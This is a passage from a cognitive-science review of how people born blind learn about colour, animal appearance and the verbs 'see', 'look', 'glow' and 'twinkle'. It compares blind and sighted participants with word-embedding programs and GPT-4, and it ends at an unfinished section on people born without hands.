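Hauptman and colleagues tested whether blind people can work out what something looks like from what it is for. They asked questions that a blind person is unlikely to have been told the answer to, such as how many colours there are on a roll of scrapbooking tape. 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people estimated the number of colours on each of 60 artefacts, which came in 30 pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours helps one object do its job but is irrelevant or distracting on the other. One pair was a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and another was fruit sweets and mild painkillers.

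Blind and sighted participants both estimated more colours for the fairy tale books and sweets, and the effect was the same size in both groups. Another 20 sighted people had rated how much having many colours would help each object do its job. These ratings correlated at 0.82 with the blind participants' estimates and at 0.84 with the sighted participants'. Both groups also named bright colours more often for objects like the books and sweets, and black and white more often for the other objects.

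To compare individuals, the team used 40 of the sighted people as a reference group. On average, the answers of the other 19 sighted participants correlated with that group's at 0.72, and those of the blind participants at 0.59. This gap is unlikely to be chance, and it doesn't seem to come from blind people guessing wildly, since they agreed with one another nearly as well as sighted people did. Given that level of agreement, a blind participant's answers should correlate at roughly 0.71 with the average of 40 other blind people. Blind people seem to share an idea of how colourful things are that differs slightly from sighted people's.

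The correlations across all 60 objects also somewhat overstate agreement, because a person could do quite well by saying "many" for anything cheerful and "few" for anything dull. A stricter test is whether people agree about which pairs differ most, for example whether the gap between fairy tale book and manual is larger than that between sweets and painkillers. On this test, the two sighted samples correlated at 0.86, while blind and sighted people correlated at only 0.51.

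Hauptman and colleagues suggest that sighted people rely partly on visual memory, while blind people rely more on what the maker intended. The sample explanations fit this. A sighted participant said of fairy tale books that "the ones we own are colorful", while a blind participant said that they are for children, and colours catch a child's attention. A blind participant also argued that a manual would need to be a single colour to be easy to find among other booklets. This is wrong about most manuals, but it is the sort of mistake people make when they reason from purpose.

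The team put the same questions to a text-only version of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, to see how much of this information is available in written language. Like people, the model gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, and the effect was equally large. Its estimates correlated with those of individual blind and sighted participants at 0.5 on average, lower than the correlations between people. On the stricter test with pairs, it correlated with blind people at 0.60, but its correlation of 0.23 with sighted people could be due to chance.

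So written language contains a lot of information about how colourful things are, but some of the model's answers were odd. For scrapbooking tape, its estimate was nearly five standard deviations above its own average, while sighted people put the tape slightly below theirs. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has anything like a causal understanding of appearance, because it could also produce its answers from an enormous store of remembered text. Its explanations don't help settle the question. For example, it began its answer about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one in the way the sighted participants had. It also may not have learned from text alone, since OpenAI introduced GPT-4 as a model that could take images as well as text.

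### Different facts, same concept?

Whether blind and sighted people share a concept seems to depend on what they use it for. Blind people sort fruit without regard to colour and often don't know the usual colour of a particular fruit, but they draw much the same inferences about colour as sighted people.

Knowing what colour bananas are is different from having the concept of colour. A blind woman who thinks that bananas are green is missing a fact about bananas, but she may still know that the next banana will probably be the same colour, that nobody chose it, and that a car is different in both respects. Many sighted people couldn't say what colour an aardvark is, but that doesn't mean they don't understand "brown".

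A blind person's concept of a banana need not be very different from a sighted person's. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted* compared how blind and sighted people mime things. For "banana", people in both groups might begin by pretending to peel one. Sighted people were more likely to then mime eating it or trace its outline in the air. The two groups shared most of what they knew but differed in the details, most of all for animals.

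Blind people do differ from sighted people in how they find out an object's colour. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, gives the example of a man blind from birth who wants his shirt to match his trousers. He may know what matching is and why other people care about it, but he has to ask someone what colour the shirt is. The review therefore treats colour as an abstract idea for blind people. If having the concept of blue includes being able to recognise blue things by eye, the blind man has only part of it. By the same standard, most people have only part of the concept of a virus, since they rely on someone else to tell them when they have caught one.

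Blind people's inferences about lemons, stop signs and enlys count against the strong embodied theory. They give colour little weight when they sort fruit, which fits more easily with a weaker theory, in which seeing makes colour a prominent part of what people know about fruit. But a lack of practice could also explain it. A greengrocer blind from birth, whose customers keep asking for red or green apples, has a reason to think of apples by colour. If she grouped the lime with the green apple in an odd-one-out task, sight would not be what gives colour its weight.

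## What people born blind know about the appearance of animals

People can learn size, shape and skin texture by touch, but not colour. Hardly anyone gets to touch a hippopotamus, though, so people born blind must learn most of what they know about the appearance of wild animals from other people. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) examines how well they learn each property this way, and how they do it.

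The main participants were 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. They read animal names on cards, in braille or print. Another 35 sighted people did some of the tasks online to provide a standard for comparing the two groups.

### Lines and piles of animals

Participants first lined up 13 animals by size and 15 by height. The average orders of the blind and sighted groups were nearly identical, but individuals' orders differed more. For size, sighted participants put 81 per cent of the animals in the same position as the online group did, and blind participants put 50 per cent. For height, the figures were 62 and 30 per cent. Guessing would place about one animal correctly, or 7 to 8 per cent. The measure is strict, because someone who put the smallest animal at the wrong end and ordered all the others perfectly would score zero.

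Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as bigger than bears and cows. Only the sighted group consistently judged bears to be bigger than cows, and giraffes to be taller than elephants.

In the main task, participants sorted 30 animals into as many piles as they liked. They did this five times, by body outline, skin texture, colour or pattern, habitat and diet. Kim and colleagues scored each pair of animals 1 if a participant put them in the same pile and 0 if not, then averaged the scores across each group. The table shows how well the resulting matrices, which cover 435 pairs, correlated. The last three columns compare each person with a group's average, leaving that person out when the average is for their own group. These correlations were averaged on a transformed scale, and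 the table shows them converted back.

| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Sighted person with sighted group | Blind person with sighted group | Blind person with blind group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Habitat | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Diet | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

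The two groups agreed closely on shape and texture but not on colour. Sighted participants sorted the animals into colour groups, such as a white pile with the polar bear, sheep and swan, and a pink one with the pig and flamingo. Blind participants' piles showed no such groups, and the blind participants hardly agreed with one another. On each physical property except colour, more than 30 per cent of the blind participants gave answers that the researchers could not distinguish from sighted people's, but none did on colour.

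For individuals, the difference between blind and sighted people on shape could be due to chance, but the differences on texture and colour could not. Kim and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the two groups also differed on diet, which isn't a matter of appearance. Blind participants had rated the animals as less familiar (2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 3.3 for sighted participants), so some of the differences may come from knowing less about animals.

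Even on shape and texture, blind and sighted participants differed in the details. Both groups separated birds, sea animals and land mammals. When sorting by shape, however, only sighted participants separated gorillas, bears, pandas, sloths, beavers and skunks from other four-legged animals such as pigs and sheep. When sorting by texture, only sighted participants put the hippo, rhino, elephant and pig in a separate group.

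*Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports the same kind of difference. Blind and sighted people rated the similarity of words within a category, and their ratings differed more for animals, such as crow and dove, than for places, such as swamp and bay. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that sighted people in industrialised societies judge animals largely by their looks, while experts and people who live closer to nature pay more attention to behaviour and ecology. They leave open whether a blind and a sighted ornithologist would agree more closely.

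### The easiest property to describe

The result for colour is odd, because colour is easy to put into words. Kim and colleagues measured this by how much sighted participants agreed on labels for their piles, using an index, *D*, that is 1 when everyone gives the same answer. *D* was 0.47 for colour, 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. Most sighted people used the same short colour labels, such as "white" or "black and white". Their shape labels were long and varied, and often fitted several piles, as "four legs" does.

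Blind and sighted people agreed most on the shape of animals and least on their colour. If blind people learned how animals look by remembering sighted people's descriptions, they should know colours best, since "polar bears are white" is short and exact, while few people could describe the outline of a beaver.

Kim and colleagues propose that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, a blind woman may have heard that an ostrich is a bird but never been told what its skin is like. She knows that birds have feathers, so she infers that ostriches do too and puts the ostrich with the pigeons when sorting by texture. She can use the same reasoning to work out that a polar bear has fur and four legs, but not what colour it is, because animals of the same kind can differ in colour, as swans and crows do.

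If blind people reason like this, they should make mistakes about animals that are unusual for their kind. In another task, participants heard the names of 30 animals and chose between scales, feathers, skin and fur for each. Sighted participants gave the expected answer 83 per cent of the time and blind participants 69 per cent. Blind participants did well on birds, and 90 per cent of them said that pigeons have feathers. But 30 per cent said that elephants have fur, 45 per cent that rhinos do and 50 per cent that hippos do, as one would expect if they were reasoning from what most land mammals are like. Over half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while three-quarters of the sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so the blind participants' answer was closer to the truth.

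It is hard to explain the belief that hippos have fur as a remembered description, because sighted people don't normally describe hippos that way. Participants must have reached it from other things they had heard.

In a third task, participants chose which of three animals had the most different shape. Sighted participants agreed with the online group 74 per cent of the time and blind participants 55 per cent, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. For wolf, gorilla and bear, 70 per cent of sighted participants chose the wolf, but 63 per cent of blind participants chose the gorilla. For parrot, giraffe and ostrich, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. Among blind participants, 63 per cent chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

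Kim and colleagues consider this perhaps their best evidence for inference from kind. But the instructions were to ignore the type of animal, and a participant who didn't know how a gorilla's outline compares with a bear's still had to choose something. She may have used type only because she knew nothing more relevant. If so, the task shows that blind people use their knowledge of kinds to fill gaps, but it is weaker evidence of how they learned the shapes they do know.

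The team also compared the piles with evolutionary distance, a measure of how long ago two species separated. For shape and texture, both groups' piles followed it about equally, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.56. For colour, the correlation was 0.03 in the sighted group and 0.21 in the blind group. Blind people seem to have relied a little on kinship when sorting by colour, where it doesn't help, but less than they did for shape and texture. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that blind people know that colour depends less on the kind of animal than shape and texture do.

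Another explanation draws on Locke's distinction between shape, which blind people know by touch, and colour. A blind person who hears that polar bears are white can only connect one word with another, and such a connection may be harder to remember. Kim and colleagues admit that their data can't fully exclude this. But they point out that blind people do learn a good deal about colour. Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied in the 1980s, knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. Unlike most of the animals in the experiment, these were familiar things in her life.

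### White elephants

The argument against learning from descriptions assumes that sighted people do mention what is easy to put into words. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, checked this in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. They counted how often each of the 30 animals appeared with each colour, both in phrases like "black crow" and in statements like "crows are black". For 23 of the animals, the most frequent colour was not the typical one. Elephants, for example, were called white more often than grey. When someone gave an animal a colour, it was the typical one only 25 per cent of the time.

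People seldom need to mention that an elephant is grey or a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found a similar bias in large collections of text, where writers mention colour less often for objects that have one typical colour than for objects that come in several. On this account, blind people may well learn colours from descriptions, but the descriptions are inconsistent, and so are the answers blind people give.

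In *Reply to Ostarek et al* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), the original team pointed out that many of the counts came from phrases such as "Red Lion Hotel" and "Pink Panther", or from the claim that hippos make pink milk. If blind people had learned from such frequencies, they should have called elephants white. But when blind participants named the colours of their piles, they gave an animal's typical colour more often than any other, so they must do more than count. Someone who hears "this crow is white" can work out that crows usually aren't, because otherwise the speaker would have no reason to mention the colour.

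Ostarek and colleagues weaken the original argument. A property can be easy to describe without anyone describing it, so poor knowledge of colour is not good evidence that blind people don't learn from descriptions. But film dialogue is doubtful evidence of what parents and teachers tell a blind child. The count also does not distinguish "black crow" from "crows are black", although only the second describes crows in general. Nobody in this exchange measured how much useful talk about animal colours blind people hear.

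Ostarek and colleagues also called the inference account circular, because people have to learn about kinds too, and probably do so through language. But this makes the account incomplete more than circular. "An ostrich is a bird" doesn't describe what an ostrich looks like, so a person can learn it first and infer the feathers afterwards. She must also have learned that birds have feathers, perhaps from someone's description or from holding a feather, before she can infer the same of thousands of species. Ostarek and colleagues conclude that learning from descriptions and learning by inference are "deeply intertwined", which fits this example.

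### From word vectors to piles of cards

A month before that exchange, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan had raised a different objection in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*. They argued that distributional information, the way words occur together, might explain much of what blind people know, without any reasoning. They tested this idea with word embeddings, the lists of numbers (also called vectors) that earlier helped to predict whether blue is cold.

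To choose between scales, feathers, skin and fur for an animal such as a shark, a program compares the vector for "shark" with the vectors for the four coverings and picks the closest one.

Predicting a sorting task takes more steps, because it requires a similarity for every pair of animals. The simplest method is to take the cosine of the angle between the two animals' vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. But that gives each pair a single number, so it predicts the same piles whether people sort by shape or by colour. One can predict sorting by shape alone by first comparing each animal with a set of shape words. The similarities to "wings", "fins" and "legs" might be as follows (the numbers are invented).

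| Animal | wings | fins | legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| crow | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| pigeon | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| shark | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Each row is now a short vector describing the animal's shape. For two rows **a** and **b**, the cosine is

cos(**a**, **b**) = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

For crow and pigeon, the top of the fraction is 0.30 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.40 and the bottom is 0.68 × 0.59, also about 0.40, so the cosine is close to 1. For crow and shark it is 0.36. The cosines therefore predict that people will put the crow with the pigeon much more often than with the shark. Thirty animals make 435 pairs, and the ranking of these pairs by cosine can be compared with their ranking by similarity in people's piles, in the same way as the rankings from two groups of people.

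Lewis and colleagues report that similarities learned from text correlated with how people sorted animals by shape, texture and colour, and that the program chose the correct one of the four coverings well above chance. It captured shape much better than colour. The similarities also reflected which animals are related, so blind people could have learned which kinds animals belong to from the way people use words.

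In *Reply to Lewis et al* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), the original team agreed that language is probably a key source of knowledge about appearance, but disputed how well the program matched people. On every property, blind and sighted people had more in common with each other than with the program. In the team's reading, the program agreed with people on shape but not on texture, although blind and sighted people agreed closely on both. It also made mistakes that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. Some of the shape words Lewis and colleagues used, including "fins" and "wings", also reveal what kind of animal something is. The program may therefore have succeeded on shape by classing animals as birds or fish, which is much how Kim and colleagues believe blind people work out shape.

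### Inference and co-occurrence

Suppose a text never mentions that ostriches have feathers, but it mentions ostriches together with eggs, nests and flocks, and other birds together with all of these and feathers. A word-embedding program will then place "ostrich" near the names of other birds, and so fairly near "feathers".

The program reaches the same conclusion that the blind woman reached by reasoning from birds to ostriches, though nobody built a rule about birds into it. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* that a model can contain inferential knowledge without an explicit mechanism for inference. Kim and colleagues also allow that models might learn appearance better by making inferences "implicitly or explicitly".

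The two sides are largely answering different questions. Lewis and colleagues show what information the use of words contains, while Kim and colleagues ask what people do with that information. Generalising from similar words could even explain the answer that hippos are furry, since "hippo" appears alongside the names of many furry animals. Such answers are evidence against rote memory of descriptions, but they don't show whether people reason about kinds or pick up patterns in text.

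The two accounts do differ about new animals. In an example from Kim and colleagues, someone told that "florbs" are a type of bird can immediately infer that they have feathers and wings. A simple word-vector program that has met "florb" in only one sentence has very little information about it. The accounts also differ about mistakes. Blind participants sometimes got hippos wrong, but they were no more likely than sighted people to say that a bird has fur or bare skin, and nobody said that a goldfish has feathers. People who reason from an animal's kind should make mistakes like the one about hippos and avoid the others. This pattern favours inference over the particular program that Lewis and colleagues used, though a better program might make mistakes more like people's.

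Later programs have made the contrast even less clear. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) tested whether four language models would extend a property from a category to its members, as people do from birds to ostriches. The models' answers depended on both category membership and how similar the two nouns were, and similarity explained many of their mistakes. The parts of their internal activity that produced the answers also reflected both. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found that larger models also do better with typical colours, despite the bias in what people write. Hauptman and colleagues' point about GPT-4's enormous store of text applies to these models too.

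There is little direct evidence that blind people rely more than sighted people on the contexts in which words appear. Anceresi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 21 Italians who had been blind since before the age of three and 21 sighted Italians heard words and made-up words, and pressed a key to say which were real. Both groups were quicker to recognise a word whose five closest neighbours, measured by cosine, were very similar to it. The effect was larger in the blind group, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The task also measured how fast people recognise Italian adjectives, not how they work out what an animal looks like, such as whether a hippo has fur.

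## What verbs of seeing and shining mean to people born blind

Kelli, the blind girl who knew that milk was white, also used the words "look" and "see". Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, who published a book about her in 1985, tested what she meant by them. Bedny and colleagues recount that when someone told her to look, she held out her hands. When the researchers asked her to keep her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. Kelli looked with her hands, but she knew that her mother looked some other way and couldn't see an object in a pocket.

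### Looking with the hands

*The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child* (Landau and Gleitman, 1984) describes tests with a blind three-year-old and four blindfolded sighted children of the same age. When told to touch a table, all the children tapped or banged it. When told to look at it, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it, while the blind child kept her head still and ran her hands all over it. When told to touch the table but not look at it, she only banged it, and once told she could look, she explored every surface. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings* (Gleitman, 1990) describes a similar test with "Look up!", in which the sighted children tilted their faces to the sky and the blind child searched the air above her with her hands.

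So she did not take "look" to mean "touch". Landau and Gleitman propose that for all the children, "look" meant exploring something with the sense they mostly relied on. The sighted children found it hard to separate looking from using their eyes. When the researchers asked them to look at the table with their hands, they still turned their faces to it and also did something odd with their hands, such as pressing their palms together as if praying.

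The blind child understood the words differently when they applied to sighted people. To let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. To show the back of her trousers, she turned her back to her mother, whichever way she had been facing. She could also hide an object by standing between it and her mother. By the age of three, then, she knew that sight, unlike exploring by hand, works at a distance and in a particular direction, and is blocked by solid things.

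### What the mother's sentences contained

The child probably did not learn that "look" meant exploring by hand just from hearing the word when something was within reach. Landau and Gleitman checked this on videotapes made before the child used any verbs. Gleitman reports that they noted whether the relevant object was within arm's reach for each of the 248 utterances containing the mother's most common verbs. It was for 72 per cent of the utterances with "look" and 39 per cent of those with "see", but for 97 per cent of those with "give" and "put" and all of those with "hold". A child who went by nearness alone would have had more reason to think that "put" meant exploring by hand.

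The exceptions mostly had a different sentence structure. When the mother said "Look at this boot", a boot was within reach. When she said "Let's see if Granny's home", she was dialling the phone, and when she told the child that she looked like a kangaroo in her overalls, no kangaroo was nearby. In the simplest sentences, such as "Look at this" and "See? This is a pumpkin", the object was within reach every time for "look" and 72 per cent of the time for "see". The numbers are small and come from one mother, with only seven such sentences for "see", and Gleitman says that dividing up the sentences took "only a little fudging".

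Sentence structure also gives clues to a verb's meaning. Giving involves a giver, a thing and a recipient, so "give" appears in sentences with room for all three. People perceive events and facts as well as objects, so "see" can take a whole clause. The table shows which sentences each of three verbs fits.

| Sentence | look | see | give |
|---|---|---|---|
| ___ at the boot | yes | no | no |
| I ___ that Granny's home | no | yes | no |
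| ___ the boot to Mommy | no | no | yes |

Landau and Gleitman call learning from such clues syntactic bootstrapping. A child who hears an unfamiliar verb uses the structure of the sentence to narrow down what the verb could mean, then uses the situation to choose among the remaining meanings. For "look", the structure suggests perception, and the boot in her hands suggests perceiving by touch. Gleitman argues that sighted children need these clues too, because watching often isn't enough. Whenever a dog chases a cat, the cat is fleeing from the dog, so a child can't tell "chase" from "flee" by looking at the scene. But she can tell them apart by noticing which animal is the subject of the sentence.

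These clues identify only a broad class of meanings. "I hear that Granny's home" and "I know that Granny's home" have the same structure as "I see that Granny's home". Kelli couldn't have learned from sentence structure that a pocket blocks her mother's view, but she could have learned it from what people told her, or from what her mother could and couldn't find.

*Seeing Through Language*, by Savic, argues that such explanations are circular, as Ostarek and colleagues argued in the case of animals. Syntactic bootstrapping does require the child to know a few nouns and something about how sentences work, but Kelli could have learned "boot" by holding one while her mother named it. A larger gap in the evidence is that the recordings show which clues her mother's speech contained but not whether Kelli used them.

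### Which words blind toddlers say

Landau and Gleitman followed three blind children and reported that blind children start saying words like "look" and "see" at around 30 months, often as early as sighted children. A larger study, *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024), looked at overall vocabulary. The parents of 40 children born blind, aged between seven months and nearly five years, ticked off the words their child said on a standard checklist. On average, the children's vocabularies were about seven months behind those of typical sighted children. Individual children ranged from 11 months ahead to more than 44 months behind, and about a fifth were ahead.

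The delay was also longer in older children, by about two weeks for each extra month of age. This is partly inevitable, because a one-year-old can't be 18 months behind, but blind children showed no sign of catching up in these years. Campbell and colleagues note in their study of the speech blind children hear that blind people are fluent by adulthood, so the children must catch up later. Perhaps the first words are hard to learn without sight, and children learn faster once they know enough words to use sentence structure. The checklist may also miss words that matter more to blind children, such as "gastroenterologist", which one parent said their child could say.

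The researchers found no clear difference between the kinds of words said by blind and sighted children with equally large vocabularies. Both groups mostly said short, concrete words that sighted adults rate as visual. But a word rated as visual can name something that blind children perceive in other ways, such as a playground, which they can hear and climb on. Blind children were less likely than sighted children to say words for things that people can perceive only by sight.

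In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared 36 blind children with 72 sighted children who had vocabularies of the same size. They reported that the sighted children were about seven times as likely to say highly visual words. Their statistical model compares odds, so this probably means a gap such as that between an 88 per cent and a 50 per cent chance of saying a word. The groups did not differ on words for sounds or on abstract words such as "tomorrow".

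Seven of the ten visual words were names of colours, and the others were "dark", "look" and "see", so the result is better evidence about colour words than about verbs of seeing. It also concerns what children say, and a child may understand a word long before she uses it. Lack of sight seems to delay these words in most blind children, which is compatible with the finding that Kelli understood two of them well at three.

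### Two thousand pairs of verbs

"Look" and "see" are among the most common verbs in English. Researchers can ask blind people for definitions to find out whether they also know how a glance differs from a stare. Landau and Gleitman asked a blind adult to define 20 vision verbs. She explained that to notice something is to perceive and understand it as well as see it, and that a person could sit on a rocking chair without noticing its colour. In 2013, Alessandro Lenci and his colleagues asked blind and sighted Italians what certain words meant, including five verbs of seeing, and collected the features they gave into lists called feature norms. People in both groups said that the verb for "peep" involved watching secretly, and that the verb for "spot" involved seeing something far away.

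Definitions leave out a lot, so Bedny and colleagues had 25 adults born blind and 22 sighted adults rate pairs of verbs from 1 (not at all similar) to 7 (very similar). There were 15 verbs of each of seven kinds:

- seeing, such as "peek" and "stare"
- touching, such as "stroke" and "pinch"
- finding things out by no particular sense, such as "investigate" and "notice"
- giving off light, such as "sparkle" and "glow"
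- sounds that people and animals make, such as "growl"
- sounds that objects make, such as "clang"
- ways of moving, such as "strut" and "roll"

The team dropped "ogle" because most participants didn't know it, which left 44 verbs of the first three kinds. Pairing every verb with every other in its group gave 946 pairs for these 44, 990 for the 45 verbs of light and sound, and 105 for the 15 verbs of moving, or 2,041 in total. Rating the pairs took six to eight hours, spread over several weeks. To check that people were paying attention, the team mixed in pairs of vegetable names used as verbs, such as "to carrot" and "to potato".

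Another 266 sighted people each rated some of the pairs online, and their average ratings served as a reference for both groups. The table shows how well each group's average ratings correlated with this reference, followed by how well individuals' ratings did. The individual figures are averages calculated on a transformed scale and converted back for this table.

| Verbs | Blind group | Sighted group | Blind individuals | Sighted individuals |
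|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Giving off light | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The small differences between blind and sighted people could all be due to chance. Blind people agreed with one another about these verbs as much as sighted people did.

To see what people based their ratings on, the team grouped the verbs by similarity, starting with each verb on its own and repeatedly joining the two most similar groups. In both the blind and the sighted group, verbs of seeing formed three clusters: long, intense looks ("leer", "gawk", "stare"), brief looks ("peek", "glance", "glimpse"), and general verbs ("look", "see", "view").

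For verbs of light, the team used multidimensional scaling, the procedure that arranges colours in a ring based on judgements of their similarity. For both blind and sighted participants, the two main dimensions were the light's intensity and its periodicity, that is, whether it is steady or comes and goes.

| | Steady | Comes and goes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | blaze | flash |
| Weak | glow | twinkle |

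Both groups also distinguished verbs of seeing from verbs of touching. Kelli, by contrast, looked with her hands. But she had been told to look herself, while the ratings didn't specify who was looking. Bedny and colleagues conclude that even blind people assume a verb like "stare" describes a sighted person unless they have a reason not to.

The groups differed more clearly over touch and sound. Blind participants' ratings of verbs of touching correlated with those of the rest of their group at 0.61, compared with 0.52 for sighted participants. For animal and human sounds the figures were 0.62 and 0.53, and for sounds made by objects, 0.48 and 0.37. Bedny and colleagues doubt that blind people have more precise ideas of these verbs because their touch and hearing are better. Blind people are better only at some tasks of touch and hearing, and if a total lack of sight doesn't make ideas of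 verbs of seeing less precise, a slight gain in touch is unlikely to make ideas of verbs of touching more precise. The researchers suggest instead that blind people talk about touch and sound more often, for example when they ask to hold something, though nobody had measured this.

These differences make the result for visual verbs more convincing, because they show that the ratings can reveal a difference between the groups. The groups could still differ on visual verbs by an amount too small to detect with this many participants.

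### Meanings or patterns of use

A blind participant might rate "peek" and "glance" as alike because they know the words turn up in similar sentences, without knowing what either means. Bedny and colleagues consider this unlikely and give three replies.

They first point out that similarity ratings correlate with performance on other tasks that require concepts, such as judging whether a robin is a bird. This defence is limited because someone who knew only which words occur together might do reasonably well at both. They also reply that blind people define visual words sensibly and use them appropriately. The best example is Kelli hiding an object in her pocket, because she could not have worked out where to hide it just from knowing which words occur with "see". But this evidence covers only a few verbs, and not the difference between "glint" and "glimmer". Finally, they note that blind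 and sighted people use the same brain regions when they draw inferences from sentences about seeing.

If blind people depended on patterns of word use more than sighted people do, word embeddings should predict their ratings better. Bao and Hasson (2024), in *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling*, compared both groups' ratings with embeddings from GloVe, a program trained on Wikipedia and news text. For verbs of light, the embeddings predicted blind people's ratings better, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.49 for sighted people. For verbs of seeing, they predicted sighted people's ratings better, with a correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.56 for blind people. For verbs of touching, they predicted almost nothing in either group. On both kinds of visual verb, the blind group agreed with the sighted reference group much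 better than with GloVe. A better program might predict the ratings more accurately, but these figures don't suggest that only blind people rely on patterns of use.

### Pruning the word vectors

Bao and Hasson mainly wanted to find differences that the correlations between groups could have hidden. Many of the 300 numbers that GloVe gives each word are irrelevant to a given set of verbs. So for each group and each kind of verb, they used a computer to search for the subset of numbers that best reproduced the group's ratings, a process called pruning. Pruning removed 19 of the numbers every time. Those numbers were highest for words such as "election", "minister" and "banker", which don't help distinguish "glance" from "stare".

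If both groups' ratings call for the same numbers, the two groups probably distinguish the verbs in the same way. Bao and Hasson measured the overlap between two subsets *U* and *V* with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2|*U* ∩ *V*| / (|*U*| + |*V*|)

The coefficient is the fraction of numbers that the two subsets share, after the larger subset is trimmed to the size of the smaller. For verbs of light, it was 0.89, so about 49 of the 55 numbers that best fitted the blind group's ratings were also among the top 55 for the sighted group. The overlap was smaller for verbs of finding out, verbs of moving and the sounds of objects.

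They then tested what information each subset contained by using it to predict how other people had rated 534 unrelated words on 65 attributes, which fall into 14 domains such as vision, emotion and social life. They conclude that blind people connect verbs of moving, and verbs for noises like "whimper" and "moan", more strongly with social and mental life than sighted people do, and that blind people's understanding of verbs like "investigate" contains less information.

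It is hard to know how much of this has to do with blindness, because the subsets differed a lot in size and a larger subset usually contains more information.

| Verbs | Numbers kept, blind | Numbers kept, sighted | Whose subset predicted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out | 25 | 126 | sighted |
| Seeing | 113 | 149 | sighted |
| Giving off light | 55 | 94 | sighted |
| Moving | 57 | 32 | blind |
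| Animal and human sounds | 88 | 62 | blind |
| Touching | 60 | 59 | blind, in 5 of 14 domains |
| Sounds of objects | 32 | 32 | sighted, in 1 of 14 domains |

Whenever one group's subset was clearly larger, it also predicted better. Bao and Hasson use the verbs of touching to argue that size isn't the only factor, but the difference there was modest. The size of a subset might reflect how much people associate with a kind of verb. It might also be an accident of the search, since for verbs of finding out, 25 numbers reproduced the blind group's ratings almost as well as 126 reproduced the sighted group's. Some subsets also worked better than others on verbs left out of the search, and those for verbs describing the sounds of objects did no better than random subsets.

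Unlike Bedny and colleagues, Bao and Hasson did not compare two sighted groups, so nobody knows how much the subsets for two such groups would differ. Bao and Hasson's analysis gives reasons to look for differences in what blind people associate with "strut" or "moan". It does little to weaken the finding that blind and sighted people distinguish "glow" from "twinkle" in the same way, and the overlap of 0.89 supports that finding.

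### Why colours vary more

Some people born blind know the colour ring well and others hardly at all, but their knowledge of verbs of seeing doesn't vary like this. Bedny and colleagues suggest that these verbs are more useful to know about than colours. If someone says that a colleague peeked at a letter, a listener can infer that the colleague saw little of it and hoped nobody would notice. The listener can seldom infer anything from the envelope being orange rather than red. Gleitman mentions a blind child who answered "Because we name them pink!" when asked why the flowers in the woods were pink.

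They also suggest that language contains better information about the verbs. Someone who hears a friend complain of being stared at all through lunch can infer that a stare may last a long time, and someone who hears "the light flashed on and off" can learn nearly everything that separates flashing from glowing.

The contrast may also partly reflect how much sighted people agree with each other. Nearly all of them put colours in the same order, so a blind person with unusual ideas about colour stands out. They agree much less about verbs of seeing, as the correlation of 0.47 shows, so an unusual idea of "peer" or "gawk" would stand out less.

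The verbs also depend less on sight than they seem to. Blind people know from sound that something can be strong or faint, brief or prolonged, steady or intermittent, and these distinctions are enough to separate "blaze" from "twinkle" and "stare" from "glance". Locke could have accepted this, because a blind person already has the parts of these ideas. Nothing in hearing or touch corresponds in this way to the difference between red and green. Verbs of seeing and shining are a weaker test of embodied theories than colours are, because a defender of these theories can say that blind people simulate a flash as something like a short, loud noise.

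Bedny and colleagues propose a harder test that uses whole sentences. For example, if Abigail glances at Leo's face across a room, does she know whether he is wearing a hat, or what colour his eyes are? To answer, people need to know how much a sighted person can see at that distance and in that time, and they can't work this out just from knowing that "glance" and "peek" are similar.

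## How people born without hands recognise hand actions

People born without hands know hand actions from watching them but not from doing them. If they are worse than other people at recognising these actions, that would suggest observers draw on their own movements as well as on sight.

### Mirror neurons and direct matching

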